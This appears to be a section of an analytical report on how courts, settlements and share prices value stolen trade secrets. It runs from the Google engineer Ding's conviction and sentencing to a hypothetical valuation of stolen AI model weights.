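Ding's lawyers argued that the files did not qualify as trade secrets, partly because they had no value of their own. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that defence lawyer Lora Krsulich compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle and said the value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into AI infrastructure. A defence expert testified that it was very implausible that anyone could use the 105 documents to replicate Google's system or even parts of it.

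Prosecutors replied that the files would have let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports. Their argument is that the files would have saved development costs and given him a head start, which doesn't require copying the whole system.

The defence was right that the value of such documents depends on what else their holder owns. Suppose the documents show how to get 5 percent more work out of the same chips. A company with $2 billion of chips would gain the equivalent of $100 million in extra hardware, while a start-up that spent its entire $300,000 on chips would gain the equivalent of $15,000.

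But this shows only that the files were worth little to Zhisuan as it stood. Its list of prospective customers included the state-owned supercomputer company Sugon and a research institute of China Mobile. Either might have gained far more from the files than Ding could, and he might have received a share of that gain by selling them a product or service. A thief could hope to earn at most what the files were worth to the best-placed buyer, and no one at the trial had to estimate that value.

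The documents would also vary considerably in value. Google's TPU designs are mainly useful to a company that can design its own chips and find a factory to make them. Its methods for linking GPUs might help more companies, since others can buy GPUs, but even these methods may not transfer easily. One Chinese company that considered hiring Ding worried that people used to Google's mostly self-built systems would struggle elsewhere.

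The defence also pointed out that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that Google's patents already described much of the technology. If a rival could learn the same things from patents and by hiring experienced engineers, it would pay only for the time and trouble the documents saved. Wide access also came up in Appian's case against Pega, where the first jury was told it was irrelevant.

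After deliberating for about three hours, the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of information. The theft verdicts mean that the jury thought the information in each category had some economic value from being secret, but they don't establish whether that value was $10,000 or $10 billion.

### Why the espionage counts fell

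In August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions but acquitted him of economic espionage. Reuters reports that the judge found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, as the espionage charge requires.

Part of the problem was timing. Prosecutors had based the theft charges on uploads that ended in spring 2023, while their main evidence of Ding's plans to work with state-controlled bodies came from that autumn. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer in December, when those plans were well under way, but the judge doubted that they had presented the download to the jury as a theft. In his ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized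 and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

The acquittals on the espionage counts cut the maximum fine from $36.75 million to $1.75 million. Each of the seven espionage counts carried a fine of up to $5 million, and each of the seven theft counts up to $250,000. The ruling concerned only Ding's state of mind, so it did not change what Google's technology was worth.

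### Intended loss when nobody has used the secret

Before sentencing, Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss. It still had its documents and supercomputers, and prosecutors had offered no evidence that Ding passed the trade-secret files to anyone or even opened them after uploading them. Prosecutors therefore relied on intended loss.

MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports the defence's reply that prosecutors could not show that Ding meant Google to lose money. The defence cited Chhabria's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going. On this basis, it argued that the sentencing guidelines recommended zero to six months, and it asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution.

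Intended loss includes harm from a plan that could never have worked, so Ding's incompetence does not settle the question. But a vague plan makes it harder to say what harm the thief intended. One of Ding's lawyers told the jury that Ding had "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did" (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)).

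A more basic difficulty is that a thief usually wants to make money, and the owner's loss may be incidental. Suppose a company spent $100 million on a chip design, and the police catch a thief who has copied it but not used it. The actual loss is close to zero in every case below, but the intended loss depends on what the thief planned to do with the design.

| The thief's plan | Intended loss ($ million) | Gain the thief hoped for ($ million) |
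|---|---|---|
| Sell copies of the chip to the owner's customers | 40 | 25 |
| Sell copies only to customers the owner could never serve | 0 | 25 |
| Publish the design to hurt the owner | 60 | 0 |

The $100 million development cost doesn't determine any of these figures. A judge may use it to estimate a loss, but prosecutors still have to connect it to harm the thief wanted to cause. They didn't make that connection in Yu Xue's case. They did better against Juan Martinez because a Gulfstream manager could identify specific jet sales the company stood to lose.

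Ding's plan was closest to the second row of the table. Zhisuan was courting Chinese companies, universities and government bodies. If Google had little prospect of selling them computing power, Zhisuan could have succeeded without taking many of Google's sales. Google's loss could have been much larger if the files had reached Amazon or Microsoft, because some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over those two companies in cloud computing. There is no sign that Ding planned to share the files with either company.

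A court also cannot use the thief's expected gain instead when there is no loss. In the second row, the sentencing loss would therefore be zero for a thief who hoped to gain $25 million, even though the design was worth a good deal to that thief.

Courts base sentencing loss on the harm a defendant caused or intended, which is defensible as a rule for punishment but makes the figure a poor measure of a secret's value when police act quickly. A loss of zero may mean that the secret was worthless, that the thief never meant to hurt the owner, or that investigators arrived before anyone could use it.

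### A year less a day

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports restitution of nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Even $25,000 is less than 2 percent of the maximum fine.

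The prison term was longer than the defence's range but very short for a theft with a large loss. It was close to the bottom of the range the guidelines recommended for Xue with no loss. Ding's sentence suggests that Chhabria either found a small loss or gave a larger one little weight. Which of these he did is unclear, since judges may go below the recommended range.

The restitution probably covers some of Google's costs from the investigation and prosecution, because there is no evidence of lost sales. It is about a quarter of what Levandowski had to pay Waymo, in a case where the agreed loss was up to $1.5 million. Restitution doesn't rise with the sensitivity of the technology either. Chenguang Gong, an engineer, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company and stole technology for detecting missile launches and protecting fighter planes. The Department of Justice reports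 that he received 46 months in prison, nearly four times Ding's term, but had to pay only $77,408 in restitution, less than half of Ding's. His $100,000 fine was larger.

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Sanctions on Ding's backers

In October 2026 the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). They were Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus funds and a partnership that one of the funds owned. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

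The State Department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023 and requires sanctions on foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of US trade secrets. The government had first used the law only in February 2026, against a Russian, his company and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)).

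So the State Department treated the theft as significant, though the trial judge had called it feeble. The two descriptions don't necessarily conflict, because the judge was describing how Ding carried out the theft, and the technology could still have been important. But the department didn't put a dollar value on Google's secrets in its announcement. Its spokesman said only that such thefts cost US industries billions of dollars a year.

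The sanctions could easily cost MiraclePlus more than its stake in Zhisuan was worth, because it funds many start-ups and losing access to American investors could affect all of them. The penalty is therefore a poor guide to what MiraclePlus thought it was buying, especially since prosecutors had portrayed it as one of the parties Ding deceived. The sanctions may matter more for future thefts. An investor who suspects that a founder has stolen files must now weigh the possible profit against the risk to its whole business, which should reduce what it will pay.

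### Lawsuits between companies

Civil cases could be more informative, because the plaintiff has to put a figure on its damages. So far, lawsuits involving AI companies have produced little evidence of this kind.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had hired away its employees to obtain secrets, including source code and information about how xAI builds and runs data centres. A judge dismissed the case for good in June 2026, so it ended without an award. The dismissal isn't evidence that xAI's secrets had no value, any more than Jinhua's acquittal showed that Micron's had none.

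Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, too recently for the case to have produced an award. Until it does, any sum Apple demands is only a claim, and Waymo's experience with its damages expert is a reason to treat early claims with caution.

In *C3.ai v. Cummins*, a dispute between a company that sells AI software to businesses and an engine maker, a jury valued five trade secrets at $23.3 million, an average of about $4.7 million each. The average could be misleading if one secret accounts for most of the total, as a collection of test scenarios did in Waymo's claim against Uber.

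No court appears to have put a monetary value on model weights yet. The closest evidence concerns what a company needs to produce them, such as Ding's documents about chips and data centres.

### Proving that a stolen method shaped a model

An engineer who leaves one AI developer for another might take a secret training method, such as a way of choosing data or adjusting the model as it learns. The old employer must show that the new one used the method before it can claim a share of the profits or saved costs.

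In earlier cases, the product often contained evidence of the theft. TSMC accused SMIC of copying its documents down to the typographical errors, and Sinovel's turbines in Massachusetts ran software compiled from stolen code. A finished AI model contains no such evidence of most training methods. It is a very long list of numbers, and people usually can't tell from the numbers which method produced them.

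Similar behaviour is weak evidence of theft too. Developers read the same research and may arrive at the same method independently, and a rival can imitate a model by training on its answers without taking any internal files. Stolen weights would be easier to recognise because the numbers would match, at least until the thief trained them further.

A plaintiff therefore needs the defendant's internal records, such as its training code, experiment logs and messages between engineers. It normally gets these only if its lawsuit lasts long enough for the judge to order the defendant to hand them over. A company may suspect that a former employee's files changed a rival's model and have no way to check before it sues. CSC got a kind of evidence that most plaintiffs never get when one of its employees was copied into Tata's emails by mistake.

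A plaintiff who proved use would still have to establish the amount of damages. One approach is to train two small models that differ only in the disputed method and compare the results. Suppose the model without the method needs 10 percent more computing power to reach the same performance. If the defendant spent $500 million training its full-size model with the method, the method apparently saved it $50 million.

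But methods that help small models sometimes help large ones less. If the difference at full size were only 2 percent, the saving would be $10 million. The surest way to measure the saving would be to train the large model again without the method, but neither side would spend around $510 million to settle a dispute over $40 million.

The saving also depends on what else the defendant knew, including any lawful method of its own that did much the same job as the stolen one.

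| Methods used | Cost of training to the same performance ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 560 |
| Only the lawful method | 510 |
| Only the stolen method | 510 |
| Both | 500 |

The plaintiff could argue that its method cuts the cost by $50 million when used alone. The defendant could reply that it already had the lawful method, so the stolen one saved it only $10 million. The defendant's figure is the better estimate of what the secret was worth to this thief, though a rival without the lawful method would have been willing to pay up to $50 million for it.

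The defendant would save more by using the method in later models, until it developed an equivalent or someone published one. The method might also have let the defendant release the model earlier, which could be worth more than the computing power saved. As in *Waymo v. Uber*, that would depend on whether the lack of the training method was what was holding up the launch.

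## What the cases show together

The disputes involved different technologies and measures of damages, but comparing them still shows which kinds of figure tend to hold up. The table adds one new case, DuPont's suit against Kolon Industries over Kevlar, a strong synthetic fibre. A Virginia jury awarded DuPont $919.9 million in 2011, but an appeals court threw out the award, and in 2015 Kolon agreed to pay $275 million, according to Rowe's *Unpacking Trade Secret Damages*.

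All sums are in millions of dollars. The last column is the payment divided by the claim, or by the first award where the table gives no claim.

| Dispute | Technology | Claim or prosecutors' figure | First award | Left after appeal | Paid | Payment as share of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and Uber | Self-driving cars | 1,859 | None | – | 153–245 in shares | 8–13% |
| Micron, UMC and Jinhua | Memory chips | 400–8,750 | None | – | 60 fine; settlement undisclosed | Unknown |
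| TSMC and SMIC, 2009 | Chip manufacturing | About 1,000 | None | – | 290 | 29% |
| Toshiba and SK Hynix | Flash memory | 1,070 | None | – | 278 | 26% |
| LG and SK | Car batteries | Over 2,700 | Import ban | – | 1,800 | Up to 67% |
| AMSC and Sinovel | Turbine software | Over 800 | None | – | 57.5 | 7% |
| Google and Ding | AI supercomputers | – | None | – | 0.19 restitution | – |
| DuPont and Kolon | Kevlar fibre | – | 919.9 | 0 | 275 | 30% |
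| Appian and Pega | Business software | – | 2,036 | 0; retrial ordered | 0 | 0% |
| Motorola and Hytera | Two-way radios | – | 764.6 | 407.4, plus copyright damages not yet reset | 232 so far | 30% |
| Epic and Tata | Health-record software | – | 940 | 280 | 280 due | 30% |
| TriZetto and Syntel | Insurance-claims software | – | 284.9 | 0; 236.9 after retrial | None reported | – |
| CSC and Tata | Life-insurance software | – | 210 | 168.5 | 213.6 with interest | 102% |

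Five of the ten known shares fall between 26 and 30 percent, but for unrelated reasons, so they don't show that a secret is worth about 30 percent of what its owner claims. Hytera is still paying, so its share will rise. Judges cut Epic's award, and half of what remained was punitive damages. TSMC may have settled for less because SMIC could not have paid in full.

The share also depends on which claim is used. AMSC's $57.5 million is 7 percent of the $800 million that prosecutors claimed, but 14 percent of the $421 million that AMSC itself claimed for the trade secrets.

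Payments vary much less than claims. The claims and first awards run from $210 million to $8.75 billion. Apart from LG's $1.8 billion, Pega's zero and Ding's restitution, the payments run only from $57.5 million to $290 million. So a $2 billion claim gives little reason to expect a larger payment than a $1 billion claim. The range is narrow partly because of how the cases were chosen, since a dispute that ended in a $5 million payment would seldom become well known.

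Bargaining power explains some of the differences. LG, which received the most, had an import ban it could give up in exchange. AMSC received one of the smallest shares, and most of its opponent's assets were beyond the reach of American courts. Hytera paid most of its $232 million after pleading guilty to a crime. TSMC is an exception. It had won on nearly every secret and was seeking to shut SMIC out of the American market, yet it accepted 29 percent.

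Law360's *The Biggest Trade Secrets Awards in the Last 5 Years* notes that judges have substantially reduced many of the largest awards since 2019. For example, *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2025), a survey by the consulting firm Charles River Associates, reports that a judge cut a jury's $452 million award to the company Insulet to $59 million. Some reductions would be expected even if juries were right on average, because the largest awards will include many in which the jury awarded too much, just as the highest bid in an auction often comes from someone who overestimated the item's value.

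CSC collected its whole judgment. Its first award was the smallest in the table and the most carefully apportioned. One case can't prove that careful estimates survive, but the awards that were overturned completely had obvious weaknesses. Appian's jury could count all of Pega's sales as profit from the theft, and TriZetto's jury counted $285 million of research that Syntel had little reason to repeat.

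### How close each figure comes to a price

The best evidence of what a secret is worth would be a sum that someone freely paid for the secret alone. None of these cases includes such a payment, but some figures come closer than others.

The sums that recipients agreed to pay for the technology before any lawsuit come closest to showing what it was worth. Jinhua promised UMC a $400 million fee to develop a memory-chip process, and Uber promised shares worth about $566 million for Otto. Neither buyer set its price to influence a jury, and each had a reason not to overpay.

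A serious objection is that the buyers in these contracts were also paying for people and lawful know-how. If a buyer did not know about the stolen files or did not want them, the files may have added nothing to the price. The contract price is therefore only an upper limit on what the buyer paid for the secrets, and the lower limit is zero.

Comparing such a deal with a similar one that involved no stolen files could narrow that range. Suppose a start-up with 50 engineers and some stolen files sells for $90 million, while similar teams without stolen files sell for $70 million. The $20 million difference is a rough price for the files, provided the teams are otherwise alike. This comparison would be hard to make for Otto and the UMC project because both were so unusual. Even so, an upper limit set by a buyer with money at stake is more informative than an estimate by an expert hired by one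 side.

In published settlements, money changed hands, but it also paid for an end to the lawsuit and often for other things. In 1997, Volkswagen settled with General Motors (GM), whose former executives had brought GM secrets to Volkswagen. *Surprisingly Small* (Searle and Vivian, 2021) reports that Volkswagen paid $100 million and agreed to buy $1 billion of car parts from GM. If GM earned a 10 percent margin on parts it would not otherwise have sold, the order was worth another $100 million.

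Awards that survive appeal rank third as evidence of what the technology is worth. Both sides have been able to challenge the calculation, but the law determines what the court measures, and much of the total may be punitive damages. Compensation alone was $56.2 million for CSC, $135.8 million for Motorola's trade secrets and $140 million for Epic, far below the first awards of $210 million to $940 million.

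Claims and indictment figures rank last as evidence of value, because the people who produce them gain from a high number and face no penalty for being wrong. The cases behind them are still useful when they make internal documents public. Waymo's $1.859 billion claim is poor evidence of value, but the lawsuit revealed what an Uber manager thought a year's lead might be worth.

This order is only a guide. CSC's award rests on a detailed calculation that Tata did not challenge on appeal, so it is better evidence than the Sinovel settlement, which probably depended mostly on how much cash Sinovel had.

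### Thefts that never produce a public figure

All these figures come from thefts that somebody discovered, reported and pursued. A thief who is never caught keeps the secret without paying damages or facing an injunction, so the public cases probably leave out some of the most profitable thefts. They also leave out thefts that nobody noticed because the thief never used the files. The known figures could therefore be too low for the most successful thefts and too high for the average one.

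Victims may also keep quiet because of embarrassment, fear of upsetting business partners or the risk that a trial will expose more of the secret, among other reasons listed by Searle and Vivian. Owners have the most to lose from exposure when the secret is valuable and the thief has not yet spread it, so their silence pushes the public figures down. Criminal cases may also leave out small thefts. *What's It Worth to Keep a Secret?*, by Reid, Searle and Vishnubhakat, cites a 2007 newspaper report that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI was unlikely to investigate frauds with losses below $150,000. If it treated trade-secret thefts the same way, criminal cases overstate the size of the typical theft.

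Most trade-secret lawsuits end without a public damages or settlement figure. Of the 674 federal cases that ended in the first half of 2025, CRA estimates that about 65 percent settled. Twenty went to trial. Companies have more reason to announce a settlement when it is large enough to matter to investors. UMC, for example, did not expect its payment to Micron to affect its finances much, and it never published the amount. Published settlements are therefore probably larger than the typical settlement.

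Courts cannot reach some thieves, including foreign intelligence agencies, whose gains can be large. Searle and Vivian cite a study by Glitz and Meyersson, which found that East German espionage narrowed the country's productivity gap with West Germany by 13 percent, and no East German factory paid damages for it. Leaving out such thieves lowers estimates of what a secret is worth to a thief, particularly where a government can supply the factories and staff to use it.

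### Why trials are not typical disputes

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that reach trial are not representative of all disputes, because each side can only estimate how strong the case is, and the two sides are more likely to disagree about the odds when the case is close.

Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the model with a line on which each point represents how badly a defendant behaved. Beyond a certain point, the plaintiff wins. Both sides know where that point is but can only estimate where their case lies.

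Suppose the plaintiff thinks the strength of its case is exactly at the threshold for winning, so it puts its chance at 50 percent. The defendant's estimate of the case's strength is one standard deviation (a typical error) lower, so it puts the plaintiff's chance at 16 percent. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the plaintiff would put its chance at about 2 percent and the defendant would put it at 0.1 percent. They would disagree about the facts as much as before, but the chances they give would differ by only 2 percentage points instead of 34.

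In the earlier settlement example, with $500 million at stake and $40 million in combined legal costs, the two sides could settle if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning were no more than 8 percentage points apart. The close case would therefore go to trial, and the one-sided case would settle.

This suggests that blatant trade-secret thefts with clear evidence often settle, while many of the cases that go to trial are ones in which it is hard to tell whether the defendant used the secret. If blatant thieves tend to gain more than others, verdicts understate the average gain from theft.

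With $50 million at stake and $10 million in combined legal costs for a trial, the two sides can settle even if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by 20 percentage points. Legal costs usually grow more slowly than the sums in dispute, so it takes less disagreement to bring a large case to trial than a small one. Verdicts therefore probably overstate the stakes in a typical dispute, even if they understate the gains from the clearest thefts.

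Priest and Klein are better known for predicting that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win about half of trials. Klerman and Lee find only modest evidence for this prediction, but strong support for the broader argument that tried cases are unusual. Trade-secret plaintiffs won 66 percent of federal trials from 2000 to 2014, according to Rowe, and 16 of the 20 trials in CRA's survey. Priest and Klein's model is consistent with these higher rates if the plaintiff has more at stake than the defendant, as an owner might if losing would encourage other rivals to copy its technology.

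### What the typical case is worth

Rowe's study is the most detailed look at ordinary awards. It covers about 150 federal trade-secret cases that reached a verdict between 2000 and 2014, roughly 6 percent of the number filed over a similar period. The average award on the trade-secret claim was $11.4 million, adjusted for inflation, but the median was zero because about half the trials produced no damages on that claim. Some winners got only an injunction.

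DuPont's award accounts for more than half of that average, and an appeals court threw it out. The second-largest award in the study, $88.5 million in a dispute between the toymakers Mattel and MGA Entertainment, was also eventually thrown out. Juries made all ten of the largest awards. The average compensation was about $9.9 million in jury trials and $226,000 when a judge decided alone, though companies may prefer juries for their biggest cases.

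More recent surveys show the same imbalance. The consulting firm Stout (2024) examined more than 9,600 federal cases filed between 2017 and 2022 and found that a few very high awards pulled the average well above the median. In CRA's survey, 51 cases produced $485 million in damages in the first half of 2025, and two of them accounted for more than 60 percent of the total. The other 49 averaged about $3.9 million, which includes some damages for claims other than trade-secret theft.

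About 42 percent of the damages juries awarded in trials between 2023 and 2025 were punitive, and so did not measure a loss or gain. ALTO Litigation's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief*, using figures from the legal-data company Lex Machina, reports more than $716 million in actual damages and $510 million in punitive damages.

Filings are still rising. CRA's *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2026) counted 1,552 federal cases in 2025, 20 percent more than in 2024. More cases should eventually mean better data on ordinary awards, but few will reach a verdict, and those that do will take years. The median case tried between 2023 and 2025 took 1,124 days to reach trial.

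The typical secret in criminal cases looks similar. Reid and colleagues studied 95 prosecutions from 1996 to 2008 under the Economic Espionage Act, which made trade-secret theft a federal crime. They recorded the lowest and highest estimates of the secret's value that appeared in each case. Low estimates were available for 29 cases, and 79 percent of them were below $5 million. The low estimates averaged $4.5 million and the high ones averaged $26.3 million.

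In the 16 cases with two different estimates, the high estimate was typically about 13 times the low one. This figure comes from the study's comparison of logarithms, which keeps a few huge cases from dominating the result. The gap is smaller than the thirtyfold range in the Alder's paint example, but it occurred in real cases in which people were valuing the same secret.

Reid and colleagues also used the sentencing guidelines to infer losses from prison terms in 41 cases. The average inferred loss was only $241,300. They suggest that judges may have been cautious about accepting uncertain valuations. But the method treats any leniency as a low valuation, and a short sentence such as Ding's may not mean that the judge found a small loss.

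Searle and Vivian later valued the secrets in 87 criminal cases from 1996 to 2020 that involved listed companies. The ordinary average was $94.8 million, but the geometric mean was only $2.7 million. A geometric mean multiplies the values together and takes a root, so very large values affect it less. For three secrets worth $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, the ordinary average is $37 million and the geometric mean is $10 million.

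| Measure | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Median trade-secret award, federal trials, 2000–2014 | 0 |
| Award higher than 80 percent of the others in those trials | 2.2 |
| Geometric mean value, criminal cases, 1996–2020 | 2.7 |
| Average award in early 2025 without the two largest | 3.9 |
| Award higher than 90 percent of the others, federal trials, 2000–2014 | 15.3 |
| Median of the nine known company payments in the comparison table | 245 |

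The median, which excludes UMC's fine and the $280 million due to Epic, is $245 million, about 90 times the typical value in the criminal cases. Neither number is a good default for every theft. A few million dollars is a sensible starting guess for a stolen customer list. A production process that a capable competitor can use is more comparable to those in the famous cases, though the largest sums are unusual even there.

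### How share prices react

Researchers can use share prices to estimate an owner's loss without relying on courts. If investors think a theft will reduce a company's future profits, its shares should fall when the news comes out. Searle and Vivian tested this on 103 thefts from listed companies that led to federal criminal cases. They estimated how each company's share price would normally have moved with the market and compared that with its actual movement around the first public report of the theft.

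On average, the shares fell between 0.04 and 0.15 percent over the 11 days centred on the announcement, depending on the method, which is too little to distinguish from chance. An earlier study by Carr and Gorman found a fall of 0.89 percent on the day of the news, but it covered only 11 cases.

Searle and Vivian go further than the evidence when they conclude that large companies may treat such thefts as a routine cost of doing business, and suggest that managers who mainly want to protect shareholders should not make guarding trade secrets a priority. For a company worth $50 billion, a fall of 0.15 percent is $75 million, more than Sinovel paid AMSC, and ordinary price movements could easily hide it. Apple's shares, for example, rose about 8 percent more than expected over the five days around the news of one theft, because they were recovering from an unrelated drop.

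Investors may also assume that the police caught the thief in time. And a share price reflects only what the owner stands to lose, so it may not change even if the theft greatly helps a company in another market.

Li, Liu and Wang (2020), in *Economic Outcomes of Corporate Espionage*, looked instead at court decisions in 137 trade-secret cases. Shares rose after favourable rulings and fell after unfavourable ones. This confirms that investors care about the lawsuits, but the share-price changes reflect only how far a ruling differed from what investors expected. If they were already certain that a company would win $500 million, its share price might not move when it did.

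Share prices fell more for the more serious thefts in Searle and Vivian's study. They fell about 2.4 percent when the secret was in the most valuable third, worth at least $12 million. They fell 6 to 7 percent when at least one defendant was a company, which can usually put a stolen secret to use faster than an individual can. However, only seven cases involved a corporate defendant, including AMSC's.

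When the Sinovel theft became public in September 2011, AMSC's shares fell 15 percent relative to the market over 11 days. This drop is a better measure of what investors thought the theft had cost AMSC than the larger one in April, before AMSC discovered the theft. But the September news also made Sinovel less likely to resume its orders.

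## How far the figures carry over to model weights

Model weights probably qualify as trade secrets. Tishler (2026) writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that they comfortably meet the legal definition. There is no court valuation of a stolen model to work from, so testing the measures of damages requires a hypothetical example.

### One stolen model under each measure

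Suppose a company steals the weights of a leading AI model and sells access to it. All of these figures are invented:

- The developer spent $1 billion on the final training run, the computation that produced the weights.
- The thief makes a profit of $50 million a month with the stolen model, and would make $10 million with the best free one.
- Free models catch up with the stolen model after six months.

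The free models are open-weight models, which anyone can download because their developers publish the weights.

The training cost is high but plausible. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates that put the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars. An older forecast by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, had the cost of the largest runs exceeding $1 billion by 2027. The gap between the two profits depends on customers paying much more for a slightly better model, and there is some evidence that they do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that an open-weight model scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a widely used index, at 30 percent of the price.

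| Measure | Calculation | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's actual loss | No customers leave | About 0 |
| Reasonable royalty | Half the thief's extra profit | 120 |
| Head start | 6 × (50 − 10) | 240 |
| Thief's whole profit | 6 × 50 | 300 |
| Saved cost: final training run | | 1,000 |
| Saved cost plus head start | 1,000 + 240 | 1,240 |
| Saved cost: all research computing | 10 × 1,000 | 10,000 |

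The developer still has the model, so its actual loss may be close to zero if the thief sells only to people the developer would never have reached. The loss could be very large if the thief published the weights, since the developer would then have to compete with a free model six months earlier than it otherwise would.

The thief's whole profit includes $60 million that it would have made anyway with a free model. Apportionment removes that $60 million and leaves $240 million, the same as the head start. A royalty would fall between the least the developer would accept and the most the thief would pay. If the developer loses no sales, that range runs from about zero to $240 million, and an even split gives $120 million. But a developer that guards its weights would probably refuse to sell them at that price, so the royalty is based on a deal that probably wouldn't have happened.

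Saved cost gives the highest figures, but they depend heavily on which costs the court counts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments, generating training data and basic research. At that ratio, a developer with a $1 billion training run would have spent $10 billion on computing for research and development, and its lawyers could argue that the thief avoided the whole amount. The thief's lawyers could use the same estimate to argue for a much lower figure, because a follower who already knows what works can skip most of the experiments.

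### What the thief would do otherwise

The head start is the best measure for a thief deciding whether to steal, because it compares the stolen model with what the thief would otherwise use. In the example, a company without the stolen weights would use a free model and wait. It would not spend $1 billion on training to earn an extra $240 million, so the theft doesn't save it $1 billion. Courts disagree about when an owner can recover the costs a thief saved, but even where the law allows it, the $1 billion figure would overstate this thief's gain more than fourfold.

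Saved cost does matter to a thief that would otherwise have trained the model itself. Let *g* be the extra profit per month from the better model and *T* the number of months until free models catch up. Let *C* be what it would cost the thief to train an equivalent, and *d* the number of months that would take. The most the weights are worth to the thief is the smaller of:

- *gT*, the profit it gives up by waiting for free models;
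- *C* + *gd*, the cost of training its own model plus the profit it gives up in the meantime.

If training takes three months, the thief in the example would lose $240 million by waiting and $1.12 billion by training its own model. Waiting is much cheaper, so the weights are worth at most $240 million to that thief. A much larger company might earn an extra $500 million a month from the better model. Waiting would cost it $3 billion and training $2.5 billion, so the weights are worth up to $2.5 billion to that company. Unlike the $240 million, this figure includes the training cost. Training becomes cheaper than waiting when the better model would earn more than about $333 million extra a month.

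The result also depends on other developers continuing to publish their weights. If they stopped, *T* could become much longer, and a thief that could afford to train its own model would have more reason to do so.

The decided cases differ from a theft of weights in several ways. Some of these differences raise the $240 million figure and others lower it. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed, using additional invented figures where necessary.

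| Change to the example | Value to the thief ($ million) |
|---|---|
| None | 240 |
| Free models catch up in four months | 160 |
| Free models close the gap gradually over six months | 120 |
| The thief has only a quarter of the chips it needs | 60 |
| The thief could copy the model by training on its answers | 145 |
| Customers won during the lead stay for two more years | 360 |
| The thief can also steal the next model | 480 |

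### Running a stolen model

Using stolen technology usually takes people who understand it. Sinovel relied on a former AMSC engineer to make the turbine software work, and Jinhua's contract with UMC paid for a large engineering team. A thief needs much less help to use stolen weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, names only one requirement besides computing power, which is the model's architecture (the structure that the weights fit into). A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

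More thieves could use stolen weights than could use most of the secrets in the decided cases, which raises the weights' relative value. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, contrasts stolen weights with stolen research methods. Weights give the thief a single working model immediately, with no further research, and the thief can also train it further or study it for clues to the developer's methods. A training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards.

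The shortage of chips lowers the value of model weights to most thieves, because serving many customers takes a lot of computing power. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Stealing a better model would not let a company in that position serve many more customers, though it might let the company charge existing ones more. The shortage may be getting worse, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

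Chips are also unevenly distributed. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. A thief with a quarter of the chips it needs would make $12.5 million a month with the stolen model and $2.5 million with a free one, so the six-month lead would be worth only $60 million.

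Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. If a court used the American developer's revenue to estimate a Chinese thief's gain, its estimate could therefore be far too high.

A thief that can't train a leading model, however much it spends, can still wait for a free one. A shortage of chips leaves it with fewer alternatives to stealing, but the stolen weights are still worth no more to it than what it would lose by waiting. The shortage also matters less to a thief that wants to use the model itself than to one that wants to sell access. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent for roughly 750 words.

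### How quickly a model ages

The insurance software that Tata took from CSC was 7 to 15 years old and still useful. A model can lose its lead within months, which lowers the value of stolen weights.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long the lead lasts by finding, for each major open-weight release, the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. Several flagship open-weight models were about two to six months behind when they came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open-weight models in early December 2026, was only 64 days behind at its release. At $40 million a month, a 64-day lead is worth about $84 million.

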